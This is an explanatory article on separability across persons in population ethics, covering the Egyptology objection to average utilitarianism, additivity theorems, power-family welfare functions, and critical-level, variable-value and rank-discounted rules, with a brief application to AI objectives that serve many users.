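# Separability across persons: should the value of one person's welfare depend on strangers?

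## What separability across persons requires

Welfare economists and population ethicists both need a way to judge how good an outcome is overall from how well each person fares. *Welfare* is a number that represents how well a person's whole life goes for that person, with zero marking a life that is neither good nor bad for them. A *population* is a collection of people with their welfare levels, and an *aggregation rule* ranks outcomes by the welfare of everyone in them. The two most familiar rules are total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which divides that sum by the number of people. A rule is *separable* across persons if people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Total utilitarianism is separable, but average utilitarianism is not, which is the basis of one of the best-known objections to it.

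Suppose a couple could have a child whose welfare would be 50, and that, leaving the parents aside, the only other people who ever live are 100 ancient Egyptians. If each Egyptian had welfare 40, the child would raise the average from 40 to about 40.1, so according to average utilitarianism the child would make the world better. If each Egyptian had welfare 60, the same child would lower the average from 60 to about 59.9 and make the world worse. Yet the couple's choice doesn't affect the Egyptians' lives.

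McMahan (1981) first made the objection in *Problems of Population Theory*, using people of the Stone Age as the example. Parfit (1984) used ancient Egyptians instead in *Reasons and Persons*: "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children." Parfit also applied the argument to the future. If people in the distant future will live extremely well, a child born now is more likely to lower the average, even if the child's life is well worth living and bad for nobody. Both philosophers wrote about what prospective parents should do. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, restates the objection as a claim about value: a new discovery about ancient Egypt could reveal that a life everyone thought was improving the world is making it worse. This version fits aggregation rules better because they rank outcomes without specifying anyone's duties.

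The number of strangers can matter as much as their welfare. McMahan considers a choice between adding 100,000 people with welfare 5 and adding 1,000 people with welfare 50 to a world of 10,000 people who all have welfare 1. Average welfare would be 4.64 with the larger group and 5.45 with the smaller one, so averaging favors the smaller group. If we also count a million people who lived in the recent past, all with welfare 1, the averages become 1.36 and 1.05, and averaging favors the larger group. With a million more people counted, the size of the new group hardly dilutes the average, so the ranking depends mostly on how much total welfare each group adds.

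### The definition

Write X and Y for the people whose existence or welfare depends on the choice, as they would be under one option and under the other. Write Z for the *background population*: all the people who exist, with the same welfare, on either option. X + Z is the population that contains everyone in X and everyone in Z. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a rule separable if, for all X, Y and Z,

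$$X + Z \succ Y + Z \iff X \succ Y,$$

where ≻ means "is better than". X plus the background is better than Y plus the background exactly when X is better than Y. Since this holds for every Z, it also covers changes to the background. If X + Z is better than Y + Z, then X is better than Y, and so X + Z′ is better than Y + Z′ for any other background Z′. Making the Egyptians happier, doubling their number or striking them out of history leaves the ranking where it was.

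Average utilitarianism violates the condition. Let Y contain only a parent with welfare 50, and let X contain the same parent and a child who also has welfare 50. Taken alone, X and Y have the same average, so they are equally good on this view. Once the 100 Egyptians are added, X + Z is better if their welfare is 40, but Y + Z is better if it is 60.

Total utilitarianism passes because Z contributes the same amount to both sums, so its contribution cancels out. The same holds if a rule first converts each person's welfare w into some value f(w) and then adds up the values. Such rules are called *additive*. One example is prioritarianism, which gives a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Additive rules are therefore separable. Proving the converse, that separable rules are additive, takes a theorem and some further assumptions.

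### Three strengths of the requirement

A person could accept part of this and reject the rest. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) therefore distinguishes three conditions, each of which implies the weaker ones. All three concern *unconcerned individuals*, people who are alive and equally well off in both outcomes being compared.

*Same-number independence* is the weakest condition. When two outcomes contain equally many people, their ranking must not depend on the welfare of the unconcerned. For example, whether it is better for Ann and Bob to have 10 each, or for Ann to have 7 and Bob 15, must not depend on how well Euclid lived. Average utilitarianism satisfies this condition because it divides each outcome's total welfare by the same number. A *rank-weighted rule*, which weights people's welfare by their place in the order from worst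 off to best off, can violate it. Suppose the weights are 3 for the worst off, 2 for the next and 1 for the best off. If Euclid's welfare was 0, the equal outcome scores 30 and the unequal one 29. If it was 20, they score 70 and 71. The ranking reverses because moving Euclid from the bottom of the order to the top changes the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's from 2:1 to 3:2.

*Utility independence* extends the same requirement to outcomes with different numbers of people. In one outcome, a parent has welfare 6 and a disabled child has 5 because the parent spends extra resources on the child. In the other, the parent spends those resources on a second child, and the parent has 6, the disabled child 0 and the second child 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead. Under utility independence, the ranking of the two outcomes cannot depend on his welfare. Average utilitarianism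 violates this requirement, because it ranks the one-child outcome higher if Euclid's welfare was above −8 and the two-child outcome higher if it was below −8. For example, if his welfare was 4, the averages are 5 and 4, and if it was −10, they are one third and one half.

*Existence independence* adds that the ranking must not depend on whether the unconcerned exist. A rule that sums welfare but subtracts 9 for every person after the fourth satisfies utility independence. For the family just described, it favours the two-child outcome by one point, whatever Euclid's welfare was. But if Euclid had a twin with the same welfare, the second child would be the fifth person in history, the penalty of 9 would apply, and the rule would favour the one-child outcome by eight points. The ranking therefore depends on whether the twin existed, which existence independence rules out. Existence independence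 is separability in the full sense of the formula above.

Blackorby and colleagues defend the full condition, existence independence, with a story about space colonists who have lost all contact with Earth, so that neither group can affect the other. If the colonists face a large social decision, existence independence lets them apply their rule to themselves alone. Under utility independence they would still need to know how many people there are on Earth, and under same-number independence they might also need to know everyone's welfare. A practical argument for existence independence is that nobody has good figures on the welfare of the dead or of people in the far future. The economists concede that someone could accept utility independence but not existence independence, on the ground that the total number of people who ever live matters in itself.

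### Effects on welfare and effects on value

Separability is compatible with people affecting one another's welfare. Envy, friendship and crowding change how well a life goes, and a person's welfare level already includes these effects. If a new neighbour's noise lowers a woman's welfare from 50 to 48, she is not an unconcerned individual, so her two welfare levels belong in X and Y, and a separable rule counts her loss in full.

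Separability excludes a further influence, in which the woman's welfare stays at 50 but the difference her life makes to the outcome varies with how strangers fare. This relies on Parfit's distinction between the value of a life to the person who lives it and the value it adds to the outcome. In Grill's example, an average view implies that a man's life contributes less to the outcome the happier his brother is. The man may well benefit from his brother's good company, but his own welfare already includes that benefit. The complaint is that his brother's happiness also affects what his life adds to the outcome after that benefit has been counted.

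People also have preferences about other people's lives. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) addresses these with the axiom of independence of outside concerns. When a decision affects only some people, the axiom requires society to set aside everyone's preferences about how things go for the people it doesn't affect. The axiom is closely related to separability and applies where the inputs are preferences, some of them about other people.

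### The separateness of persons

Separability differs from the *separateness of persons*, an objection to utilitarianism that John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Critics complain that utilitarians treat a burden one person bears for someone else's sake like a burden a person accepts today for their own larger benefit next year, even though the person who bears a burden for someone else may get nothing back. This objection concerns trade-offs among the people a choice affects, while separability concerns the people the choice does not affect.

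Whether a rule is separable does not determine whether Rawls's objection applies to it, or vice versa. Total utilitarianism is separable and is the main target of the objection. Average utilitarianism makes the same trade-offs when the number of people is fixed, so the objection applies equally to it, but it is not separable. *Leximin* favours the outcome whose worst-off person is better off, and settles ties by looking at the next worst off, and so on. It forbids the sacrifices of the badly off that trouble the critics, and it is separable for a fixed number of people. This is because it compares two outcomes at the lowest welfare level where they have different numbers of people, and an unconcerned individual adds one to both counts at the same level, which leaves the comparison unchanged.

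### How far the Egyptian case reaches

The Egyptology objection is persuasive, but it is less clear how much of separability it supports. The problem may come only from the distance in time. Grill proposes averaging welfare only over people born in the same period and then summing the averages, so that ancient Egypt does not affect decisions about births today. For future people, he finds some dependence on contemporaries tolerable. If the population of 2207 turns out to be double what planners expected, he does not find it implausible that a benefit to one person born that year is worth half as much as it seemed.

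Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that the objection does not depend on distance in time. They imagine a woman in ancient Mesoamerica who is deciding whether to have a child. The Egyptians were her contemporaries, but they lived across an ocean that neither people could cross, and their prosperity seems no more relevant to her choice than to the same choice today. This looks right, so a rule cannot escape the objection just by changing which people it averages over.

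But the same authors do not think that anyone moved by the Egyptian case must accept separability between all people. Someone might hold that inequality is bad only between people who stand in certain relationships, such as members of one political community. That view violates separability, since the value of adding a person could depend on how well off their unaffected neighbours are. It may be mistaken, but it is not absurd in the way that consulting Egyptologists is. McMahan had already allowed that comparing a child with its contemporaries might matter on grounds of equality. So the Egyptian case is strong evidence for ignoring strangers who have no morally significant connection to the affected people, but much weaker evidence for ignoring everyone the choice does not affect.

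### Certain outcomes, risky prospects and objectives for AI

All of the conditions above concern how to rank outcomes that are certain to follow from a choice. Ranking *prospects*, options whose outcomes are uncertain, requires a further rule. Tarsney and Thomas mention two for average utilitarianism alone. One is to maximise expected average welfare, and the other is to maximise expected total welfare divided by expected population size.

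Separability matters in practice for an AI system whose objective covers many people. Suppose the system must choose between an action that leaves two of its users, Ann and Bob, at 10 and 10 and one that leaves them at 7 and 15. If its objective is the rank-weighted rule from earlier, the right action depends on whether a third user, whom neither action affects, is at 0 or at 20. The system therefore needs facts about a stranger to choose correctly for Ann and Bob, which it would not need with a separable objective.

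If an action affects only Ann and its result is certain, any objective that counts it as an improvement to benefit one person without making anyone else worse off will favour whatever is best for Ann, however strangers fare. Strangers' welfare can matter when the system trades one user's welfare against another's, when results are uncertain, or when the system's actions change who exists.

Such an objective also lets outsiders manipulate the people who hold it. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy who want average utilitarians in the Milky Way to act as total utilitarians would. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of small animals with lives of almost zero welfare and send proof of it. The average in the universe would fall towards zero, and the average utilitarians in the Milky Way would then count any new life with welfare noticeably above zero as an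 improvement.

None of this shows that an AI's objective should be separable, because the people it serves may hold inseparable values. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) calls a priority inseparable at a query when which of two answers is better can depend on what happens elsewhere. The paper argues that realistic priorities behave this way, and its main example is egalitarianism. For someone with such priorities, a question that mentions only Ann and Bob may have no single right answer.

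## Why separability leads to sums when the population is fixed

Additive rules are separable. Conversely, if the same three or more people exist in every outcome, a separable rule that meets a few other conditions must be additive. Anyone who accepts separability and those conditions can choose only how much each level of welfare counts.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, give the result for welfare. Take a rule that ranks every possible distribution of welfare among n people, with n at least three, and suppose that the ranking contains no cycles. For a fixed population, separability amounts to same-number independence. The theorem has three other conditions. *Continuity* means that small changes in welfare never make the ranking jump from worse to better without passing through a point where the options are equally good. *Strong Pareto*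 means that an outcome is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. *Anonymity* means that it makes no difference which person has which welfare level. A rule meets all four conditions exactly when there is a continuous, increasing function g such that

$$(u_1,\dots,u_n) \succeq (v_1,\dots,v_n) \iff \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(u_i) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(v_i),$$

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". Without anonymity the ranking is still a sum, but each person can have a different function, so Ann's welfare might count for more than Bob's.

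The mathematics comes largely from the theory of consumer choice, where the parts of an option are goods instead of people. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved the general theorem. Fleming (1952), in *A Cardinal Concept of Welfare*, had already derived a version of it from ethical postulates. Blackorby and colleagues' proof relies on a 1968 theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, made separability an axiom of social choice theory, though they used it to single out leximin.

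Preferences over goods often violate separability. In his *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, Bergstrom describes a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle when she has ten gallons of gasoline, but not when she has none. Welfare levels are less open to this kind of counterexample because they already reflect people's effects on one another.

### One choice under five rules

Suppose option A gives Ann a welfare of 2 and Bob 12, while option B gives Ann 5 and Bob 7. A third user, Cleo, has welfare z under both. The table shows which option is better under each of five rules, along with the scores for rules that assign them. *Maximin* ranks options only by the worst-off person's welfare and, unlike leximin, does not break ties.

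| Rule | Cleo at 1 | Cleo at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | A, 15 to 13 | A, 34 to 32 |
| Sum of logarithms | B, 3.56 to 3.18 | B, 6.55 to 6.17 |
| Leximin | B | B |
| Maximin | tie, 1 to 1 | B, 5 to 2 |
| Rank weights 3, 2, 1 | B, 20 to 19 | A, 50 to 49 |

Total welfare and the sum of logarithms rank the options differently, but neither ranking depends on Cleo's welfare. Leximin ranks B higher whatever her welfare is. The rank-weighted rule's ranking reverses when her welfare passes 11 because, as in the earlier example with Euclid, her place in the order changes the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's.

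Rank-weighted rules with positive weights are continuous and anonymous and satisfy strong Pareto, so separability is the only condition they fail. They do satisfy a restricted form of it, which covers only comparisons where everyone keeps the same place in the order. In the example, Cleo's welfare can vary freely below 2 or above 12 without affecting the verdict. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, report a theorem by Udo Ebert showing that this restricted form, together with the other three conditions and a requirement about measurement, yields exactly the rank-weighted rules. The dispute between these rules and additive ones is therefore about whether a person's place in the order should matter, which depends on one's view of equality.

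Maximin fails in a milder way. Changing Cleo's welfare never reverses its ranking, but when she is the worst off under both options, maximin ranks them equally even though Ann has 2 under one and 5 under the other. This is enough to violate the theorem's separability condition. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples showing that Gorman's result fails if separability is only "nonstrict", meaning that changes in unaffected people's welfare can turn a strict ranking into a tie. Maximin is such a case. It is continuous and anonymous, but no sum of functions of individual welfare reproduces its ranking.

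### How a third person supplies a scale

The proof can use a small improvement for Cleo as a yardstick, such as a rise in her welfare from 1 to 2. With all three people starting at 1, we find the level Ann would have to reach, with Cleo left at 1, for her gain to be exactly as good as Cleo's. Bob is unconcerned in this comparison, so by separability that level is the same however well off he is. We then start with Ann at her new level, find the next level that matches the yardstick, and so on. This gives a ladder of welfare levels for Ann, with each step worth one yardstick. The same procedure gives a ladder for Bob that doesn't depend on Ann's welfare.

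One more rung for Ann is therefore exactly as good as one more rung for Bob, wherever each of them starts. If Cleo's welfare is fixed, an outcome's rank depends only on the total number of rungs Ann and Bob have climbed. The function g assigns each welfare level its rung number.

Suppose, for example, that the ranking multiplies everyone's welfare together. Each rung then doubles a person's welfare, so the ladder runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. If Ann is at 8 and Bob is at 2, she has climbed three rungs and he has climbed one, for a total of four. If both are at 4, they have climbed two rungs each, which is also four. The ranking also treats these outcomes as equally good, since both products are 16. The number of rungs a person has climbed is the base-2 logarithm of their welfare, so counting rungs replaces the product with a sum of logarithms.

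Using smaller yardsticks adds levels between the rungs, and continuity guarantees that the gaps shrink to zero. Measuring Cleo's welfare against one of Bob's rungs gives her scale, and anonymity makes all three scales the same. Only the starting level and the size of the yardstick are arbitrary, so two additive scales for the same ranking can differ only by added constants and a common multiplier, as Bergstrom explains. The ranking therefore determines how much more one gain counts than another.

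### Why two people are too few

With only Ann and Bob, there is no third person to serve as a yardstick. If one of them is unconcerned, the choice affects only the other, and strong Pareto already settles it. Separability therefore adds nothing here, or "loses its bite", as d’Aspremont and Gevers put it.

Bergstrom gives an example of a two-part ranking that can't be represented as a sum. It scores each outcome (a, b) by a + b + ab², where a is Ann's welfare and b is Bob's. Outcomes (1, 1) and (3, 0) both score 3, while (3, 2) and (8, 1) both score 17. If a sum represented the ranking, adding these two equalities and cancelling the common terms would make (1, 2) and (8, 0) equally good, but they score 7 and 8.

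With two people, separability doesn't guarantee a sum, even if we add anonymity. One counterexample gives the worse off person's welfare weight 2 and the better off person's weight 1. Then (0, 4) ties with (1, 2), and (1, 4) ties with (2, 2). If this ranking came from a sum, these ties would mean that the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 1 to 2. But (0, 3) also ties with (1, 1), so the step from 0 to 1 would be worth as much as the step from 1 to 3. A welfare level of 3 would then count for no more than a level of 2, which strong Pareto rules out.

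For two people, the cancellation property has to be a separate assumption. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) makes the same point about the closely related hexagon condition, which follows from separability if at least three components matter, but not if only two do. Geometrically, if we plot Ann's welfare on one axis and Bob's on the other and draw curves through equally good outcomes, the ranking is a sum when the axes can be stretched until all the curves become parallel straight lines. Debreu built his proof on a theorem about when three families of curves in a plane can be straightened in this way. Here the families are the two sets of grid lines and the curves of equal goodness.

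The exception for two people matters little in practice. The theorem applies as long as there is a third person, even one the choice does not affect, and almost every real choice leaves someone unaffected.

### Leximin and the need for continuity

Leximin is separable and anonymous and satisfies strong Pareto, but it isn't continuous. In one outcome, Ann has a and the other two have 5. In a second, Ann has 2 and the others have 3. Leximin ranks the first outcome lower if a is below 2 and higher if a is 2 or more, so the two outcomes are never equally good.

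The ladder needs such points of equality. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) isolates the property that continuity provides, *restricted solvability*: if one level for Ann is too low to balance a comparison and another is too high, some level in between balances it exactly. This property can replace continuity in the theorem. Leximin lacks it, so the ladder stops after the first rung. That rung takes Ann from 1 to 2, matching Cleo's rise. The second would have to raise Ann high enough to match an outcome where both women have 2, while Cleo stays at 1, but no level is high enough, and using a smaller yardstick doesn't help.

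In fact no real-valued score can represent leximin when welfare can take any real value. For each real number t, an outcome where Ann has t and everyone else has t + 2 is better than one where Ann has t and everyone else has t + 1. The better outcome must have a higher score, so there is a gap between the two scores. Both outcomes for a larger t are better than both for a smaller t, so the gaps for different values of t never overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contains, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

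The problem arises because welfare can vary continuously. If welfare came only in whole numbers, leximin for three people would rank outcomes the same way as the sum of −4^(−w), where w is a person's welfare. This function is so steep that one person at a given level counts for more than three people one level higher.

D'Aspremont and Gevers defend continuity by arguing that small errors in measuring welfare should have only a limited effect on the ranking. Under leximin, an error of 0.01 in the worst-off person's welfare can outweigh any loss to people who are better off. This is a good practical reason for continuity, but defenders of leximin could reply that the problem is with the measurements.

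### From ignoring the dead to ignoring everyone unaffected

The Egyptian case supports ignoring people who died long ago, but separability requires ignoring everyone who is unaffected, including neighbours. Blackorby and colleagues describe outcomes by people's birth dates and lengths of life as well as their welfare. They assume that two outcomes are equally good if each person is equally well off in both, even if people live at different times in the two. They prove that, given this assumption, a ranking that ignores unaffected people whose lives are over must ignore all unaffected people.

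Suppose Cleo is a contemporary of Ann and Bob. Options A and B each have a variant in which Cleo lived a thousand years earlier and everyone's welfare is unchanged. Each variant is exactly as good as the original. Cleo is long dead in both variants, so her welfare can't affect which variant is better. It therefore can't affect the ranking of A and B either.

Anyone who thinks the value of a person's welfare can depend on contemporaries but not on ancient Egyptians must therefore hold that it matters in itself when people live. On Grill's proposal to sum the average welfare of each period, for example, moving a person to a less crowded century can change the sum even if nobody's welfare changes. This is a real objection, though perhaps not a decisive one for someone who thinks that inequality is bad only among people who share a society.

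A version of the theorem still applies to such a view. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) states that if preferences over groups of goods are continuous and separable between at least three groups that matter, they can be represented by a sum with one term for each group. By the same reasoning, if communities have fixed members and unaffected communities make no difference to the ranking, the value of an outcome is a sum over communities, and each community's term can reflect the inequality inside it.

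### How much priority the worse off get

The theorem places almost no restrictions on the function g. The rule is total utilitarianism if g is a straight line, and prioritarian if g flattens out as welfare rises. But g can also get steeper. For example, adding up the squares of people's welfare is separable when welfare is positive, and it favours option A by 148 to 74 before counting Cleo's contribution, which is the same in both options. Separability therefore doesn't support giving priority to the worse off.

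Separability also doesn't support counting all gains equally. Blackorby and colleagues show that a direct argument for total welfare would require any given increase in welfare to be equally good whoever receives it. Together with a weak Pareto condition, this premise yields total utilitarianism without assuming separability. But anyone attracted to giving priority to the worse off will reject it. Harsanyi's theorem instead derives sums of welfare from assumptions about choices under risk.

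### Scale invariance and the power family

Suppose everyone's welfare is positive. The choice narrows further if we assume *scale invariance*, which means that the ranking stays the same when we multiply all welfare levels by the same positive number. This condition is natural if welfare has what Nebel (2024) calls an interpersonal ratio scale, on which it makes sense to say that Ann is twice as well off as Bob.

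Under scale invariance, summing g(bw) must produce the same ranking as summing g(w), for every positive b. Two additive scales for one ranking differ only by constants and a common multiplier, so

$$g(bw) = \alpha(b)\,g(w) + \beta(b).$$

Assume for simplicity that g is smooth, with a positive slope. Differentiating with respect to w gives b g′(bw) = α(b) g′(w). Setting w = 1 shows that α(b) = b g′(b)/g′(1), and substituting this back gives

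$$g'(bw)\,g'(1) = g'(b)\,g'(w).$$

Only power functions satisfy this equation, so g′(w) is proportional to w^(r−1) for some number r. Integrating leaves three cases, apart from constants that don't affect the ranking:

$$g(w) = \begin{cases} w^{r} & r>0 \\ \ln w & r=0 \\ -w^{r} & r<0. \end{cases}$$

Economists call this the Bergson family. *Additive Utility Functions and Linear Engel Curves* (1971) already described the corresponding result in consumer theory as well known, and d'Aspremont and Gevers credit Blackorby and Donaldson with the forms used in social choice. In *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, Cousins (2021) instead uses power means, which rank outcomes the same way but keep the original units.

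How much priority the worse off get now depends on one number, r. A small gain to someone with half of another person's welfare counts 2^(1−r) times as much as the same gain to the other person. It therefore counts equally at r = 1, twice as much at r = 0 and four times as much at r = −1. As r falls without limit, the rule approaches leximin. In the running example, A is better if r is above about 0.504 and B is better if it is below. Adding up square roots (r = 0.5) therefore favours B, by 4.882 to 4.878 before adding Cleo's contribution.

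At r = 0 the rule ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's welfare, because the sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product. This is the *Nash product*, named after John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. Option B wins by 35z to 24z, and Cleo's welfare, z, cancels as a common factor. The ranking also stays the same when each person's welfare is multiplied by a different positive number, which is a stronger property than scale invariance. For example, multiplying only Ann's welfare by 10 changes the scores to 350z and 240z, and B still wins. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that, for positive welfare, a continuous and anonymous rule that satisfies strong Pareto and has this stronger property must be the Nash product. The rule therefore requires a zero of welfare for each person but no common unit.

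The ranking by products can depend on where zero is set. Moving the zero point down by 6 raises every welfare level by 6, so option A now gives Ann and Bob 8 and 18, and B gives them 11 and 13. The products are 144 and 143, so A ranks higher, though nobody's life has changed. Total welfare is 2 points higher under A on either scale.

If neither the zero nor the unit of the common scale has any significance, total utilitarianism is the only rule that meets the theorem's four conditions. Blackorby and colleagues attribute this result to Eric Maskin. D'Aspremont and Gevers ended their 1977 paper by asking which rules would remain without continuity. A year later, Robert Deschamps and Gevers found that these are leximin, its mirror image that favours the best off, and rules that agree with total utilitarianism whenever the totals differ. So a prioritarian who uses anything other than leximin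 needs a scale with more structure than this.

Negative welfare is a problem for the power family too. The natural extension, which Blackorby and colleagues describe, counts welfare below zero as −β|w|^r, with r and β positive. With r = ½, raising someone from −4 to −3 adds about 0.27β, while raising someone from −1 to 0 adds β, so the rule favours the less badly off. With r above 1, it favours the better off among people above zero. Only r = 1 with β at least 1 avoids favouring inequality somewhere, and that rule does no more than give extra weight to welfare below zero. A system whose users might have lives below zero therefore can't express concern for the worse off just by picking a value of r.

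Whether scale invariance is plausible depends partly on what the numbers measure. In a textbook on fair division, Moulin contrasts the distance from a person's home to a facility, which is an objective fact, with a taste for cake or art, which has no common scale. But even with a perfect scale, we wouldn't have to accept scale invariance. Morreau and Weymark (2016) point out that the standard framework doesn't distinguish a real change in people's welfare from a change in the scale used to measure it. A real doubling of everyone's welfare might change the ranking, even though a change of unit shouldn't.

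A rule that sums −e^(−w/10), where w is welfare in good years of life, favours option B in the running example, but it would favour A if everyone had a tenth as much welfare. The rule can still accommodate a change of units. If welfare is measured in months, replacing 10 with 120 keeps every ranking the same. Excluding the rule by scale invariance therefore requires the moral claim that the right trade-off between two people depends on the ratio of their welfare levels, not on their absolute levels. Someone could reasonably reject that claim and keep separability.

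The theorem also doesn't require g to be the same for groups of different sizes. A rule could use logarithms for three people and square roots for four and still meet all the conditions, because each condition only compares outcomes with the same number of people. Blackorby and colleagues rule this out with a *population substitution principle*. It lets us replace the welfare levels of any subgroup with a single level for all its members, provided that the two distributions would be equally good if the subgroup existed alone. Under the Nash product, for instance, Ann at 2 and Bob at 8 could both be moved to 4, whoever else exists. Together with continuity, anonymity and strong Pareto, the principle requires the same g for every population size, including groups of two. It doesn't determine whether adding a fourth person makes an outcome better.

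## When the number of people can change

Whether adding someone makes an outcome better depends on the existing population's *critical level*, the welfare at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Blackorby and colleagues show how much existence independence settles. If a rule satisfies it along with anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity, and if every population has a critical level, the rule must rank populations by

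$$V = \sum_i \left[\,g(w_i) - g(c)\,\right],$$

where the sum covers everyone who exists, $w_i$ is a person's welfare, and g and c are the same for every population. Economists call this family *critical-level generalised utilitarianism*. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson first characterised it in 1984, and Teruji Thomas's *Separability and Population Ethics* (2022) is a more recent treatment. Total utilitarianism is the member with c = 0 and a straight line for g.

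### One critical level for every population

Suppose Ann and Bob exist, and adding Cleo at welfare c leaves the outcome exactly as good. Now take any other population, such as a million people on a distant planet. Existence independence lets us add the million to both sides of the comparison, so adding Cleo to Ann, Bob and the million also leaves the outcome exactly as good. Ann and Bob are unconcerned too, so we can remove them from both sides. Adding Cleo to the million alone therefore leaves the outcome exactly as good, which means that c is the critical level for that population too.

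Once c is fixed, we can compare populations of different sizes by adding people at c to the smaller one, which leaves the value of its outcome unchanged. To compare two people with five, we add three such people to the two. Both outcomes then contain five people, so the fixed-population theorem applies, and subtracting 5g(c) from both sums gives the formula. The function g must be the same for every population size because a ranking of three-person outcomes stays the same when an unaffected fourth person joins both. The exception for two people also disappears, because we can always add an unaffected third.

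In *Separability of People*, a chapter of *Weighing Lives*, Broome (2004) states that people are separable exactly when the critical level, the welfare level at which adding someone is neutral, never varies with the context. So a rule is not separable if its critical level changes when strangers' lives change.

In the earlier family example, if g is a straight line, the one-child outcome (6 and 5) scores 11 − 2c and the two-child outcome (6, 0 and 6) scores 12 − 3c. The one-child outcome is therefore better exactly when c is above 1, whether or not Euclid or his twin ever lived.

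### Average and variable-value rules

Average utilitarianism scores a population by

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i.$$

Under average utilitarianism, the critical level is the average welfare of the existing population, so it depends on everyone's welfare. It can be negative. If two people have welfare 6 and −14, their average is −4, and adding a person at −2 counts as an improvement even though that person's life is bad for them.

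In a case from Tarsney and colleagues, ten people each have welfare 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 99/11 = 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 102/12 = 8.5. Judged by average welfare, adding one bad life is therefore better than adding two good ones. If the ten had never existed, the averages would be −1 and 1, and the ranking would reverse.

*Variable-value rules* are a compromise between totals and averages. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a family of them in 1986, which multiplies average welfare by a number that depends on population size:

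$$V = a(n)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i.$$

If a(n) = n, this is total welfare, and if a(n) is constant, it is average welfare. In 1983 the philosopher Thomas Hurka suggested that a rule should resemble total welfare for small populations and average welfare for large ones. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate this with a(n) equal to 1 for one person, 2 for two, 2.6 for three and 3 for any larger number.

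Suppose two people each have welfare 10 and we add a third at 4. The score rises from 20 to 20.8, so the addition is an improvement. If there had already been three people at 10, adding the person at 4 would have lowered the score from 26 to 25.5. Whether adding this person is an improvement therefore depends on whether another stranger with welfare 10 already exists.

These rules also have the same problem as averaging. In the ten-person case, the multiplier is 3 for both options, so the rule again favours adding the bad life. A multiplier that levels off more slowly would only move the problem to larger populations. Someone must also decide how many people count as a large population, and Blackorby and colleagues find it hard to see how to do this without considering how many people the solar system or the universe could support. But facts about what is possible shouldn't determine what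 is valuable.

### Rank-discounted rules

Another way to limit the value of adding people is to rank everyone by welfare and give each successive person a smaller weight. Sider's (1991) principle GV does this for good lives, starting with the best off. But with weights of 1 and ½, changing two people's welfare from 10 and 2 to 11 and 1 raises the score from 11 to 11.5, so transfers of welfare from the worse off to the better off count as improvements under GV.

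Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, start with the worst off instead. The rule they had proposed in 2014 is

$$V=\sum_{r=1}^{n}\beta^{\,r-1}\left[\,g(w_{[r]})-g(c)\,\right],$$

where β is between 0 and 1, $w_{[1]}$ is the welfare of the worst-off person, $w_{[2]}$ that of the next worst off, and so on. Here c is only a parameter, because the critical level varies with the population.

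The weights have a finite sum, which is at most 10 when β = 0.9. So if g is a straight line and c is zero, any number of lives at welfare 1 scores less than a single life at 10. This is the rule's main attraction. The rule also moderates a conflict between generations. Suppose a sacrifice today would bring a small, equal benefit to each of many future people. Under a prioritarian sum, the sacrifice always counts as an improvement once those people are numerous enough, while under leximin it never does if everyone starts out equal. Rank-discounting can avoid both extremes.

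The drawback is that the rule's verdicts depend heavily on strangers. With β still at 0.9, suppose a policy raises Ann, the worst-off person, from 1 to 2, but lowers each member of a well-off group from 150 to 100. If nobody else exists, the policy makes things worse, since even one such loss counts for 45 and Ann's gain counts for only 1. If there are also a hundred unaffected people at welfare 50, the well-off group ranks so far up the order that its members' combined weight is below 0.00024, and the policy counts as an improvement however many people lose 50. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge the general point that anyone who uses such a rule must take account of the existence and welfare of people whom a policy doesn't affect.

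The critical level also changes. It is 1 for one person at 10, about 6.5 for ten people at 10, and almost 10 for a very large number at 10. Tarsney and Thomas find that, against a large background population, adding anyone below the highest welfare level in that population will often make things worse. Like averaging, the rule ranks adding one person at −1 to the ten people (a score of 57.6) above adding two at 1 (54.7).

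### Summing the averages of generations

Grill's rule adds up average welfare across periods of birth:

$$V=\sum_t a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the average lifetime welfare of everyone born in period t. A long future of good lives is then much better than an empty one, as on the total view, but the number of people in each generation has no value of its own.

Grill counts each life once, in the period of the person's birth, because counting it in every year it lasts can make an early death count as an improvement. Suppose one person lives for 80 years with lifetime welfare 90. A second can live for 80 years with lifetime welfare 50, or die at 70 with 48. If each life counted in every year it lasted, the sum of the yearly averages would be 5,600 if the second person lived to 80 and 5,730 if they died at 70, even though dying earlier is worse for them and affects nobody else.

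But it doesn't protect everyone's interests. Tarsney and colleagues describe two outcomes, A and B, with the same three people. Each person's welfare is 1 lower in B, and the person with welfare 21 in A is also born later in B.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the first period | 21 and 31, average 26 | 30, average 30 |
| Born in the second period | 11, average 11 | 10 and 20, average 15 |
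| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

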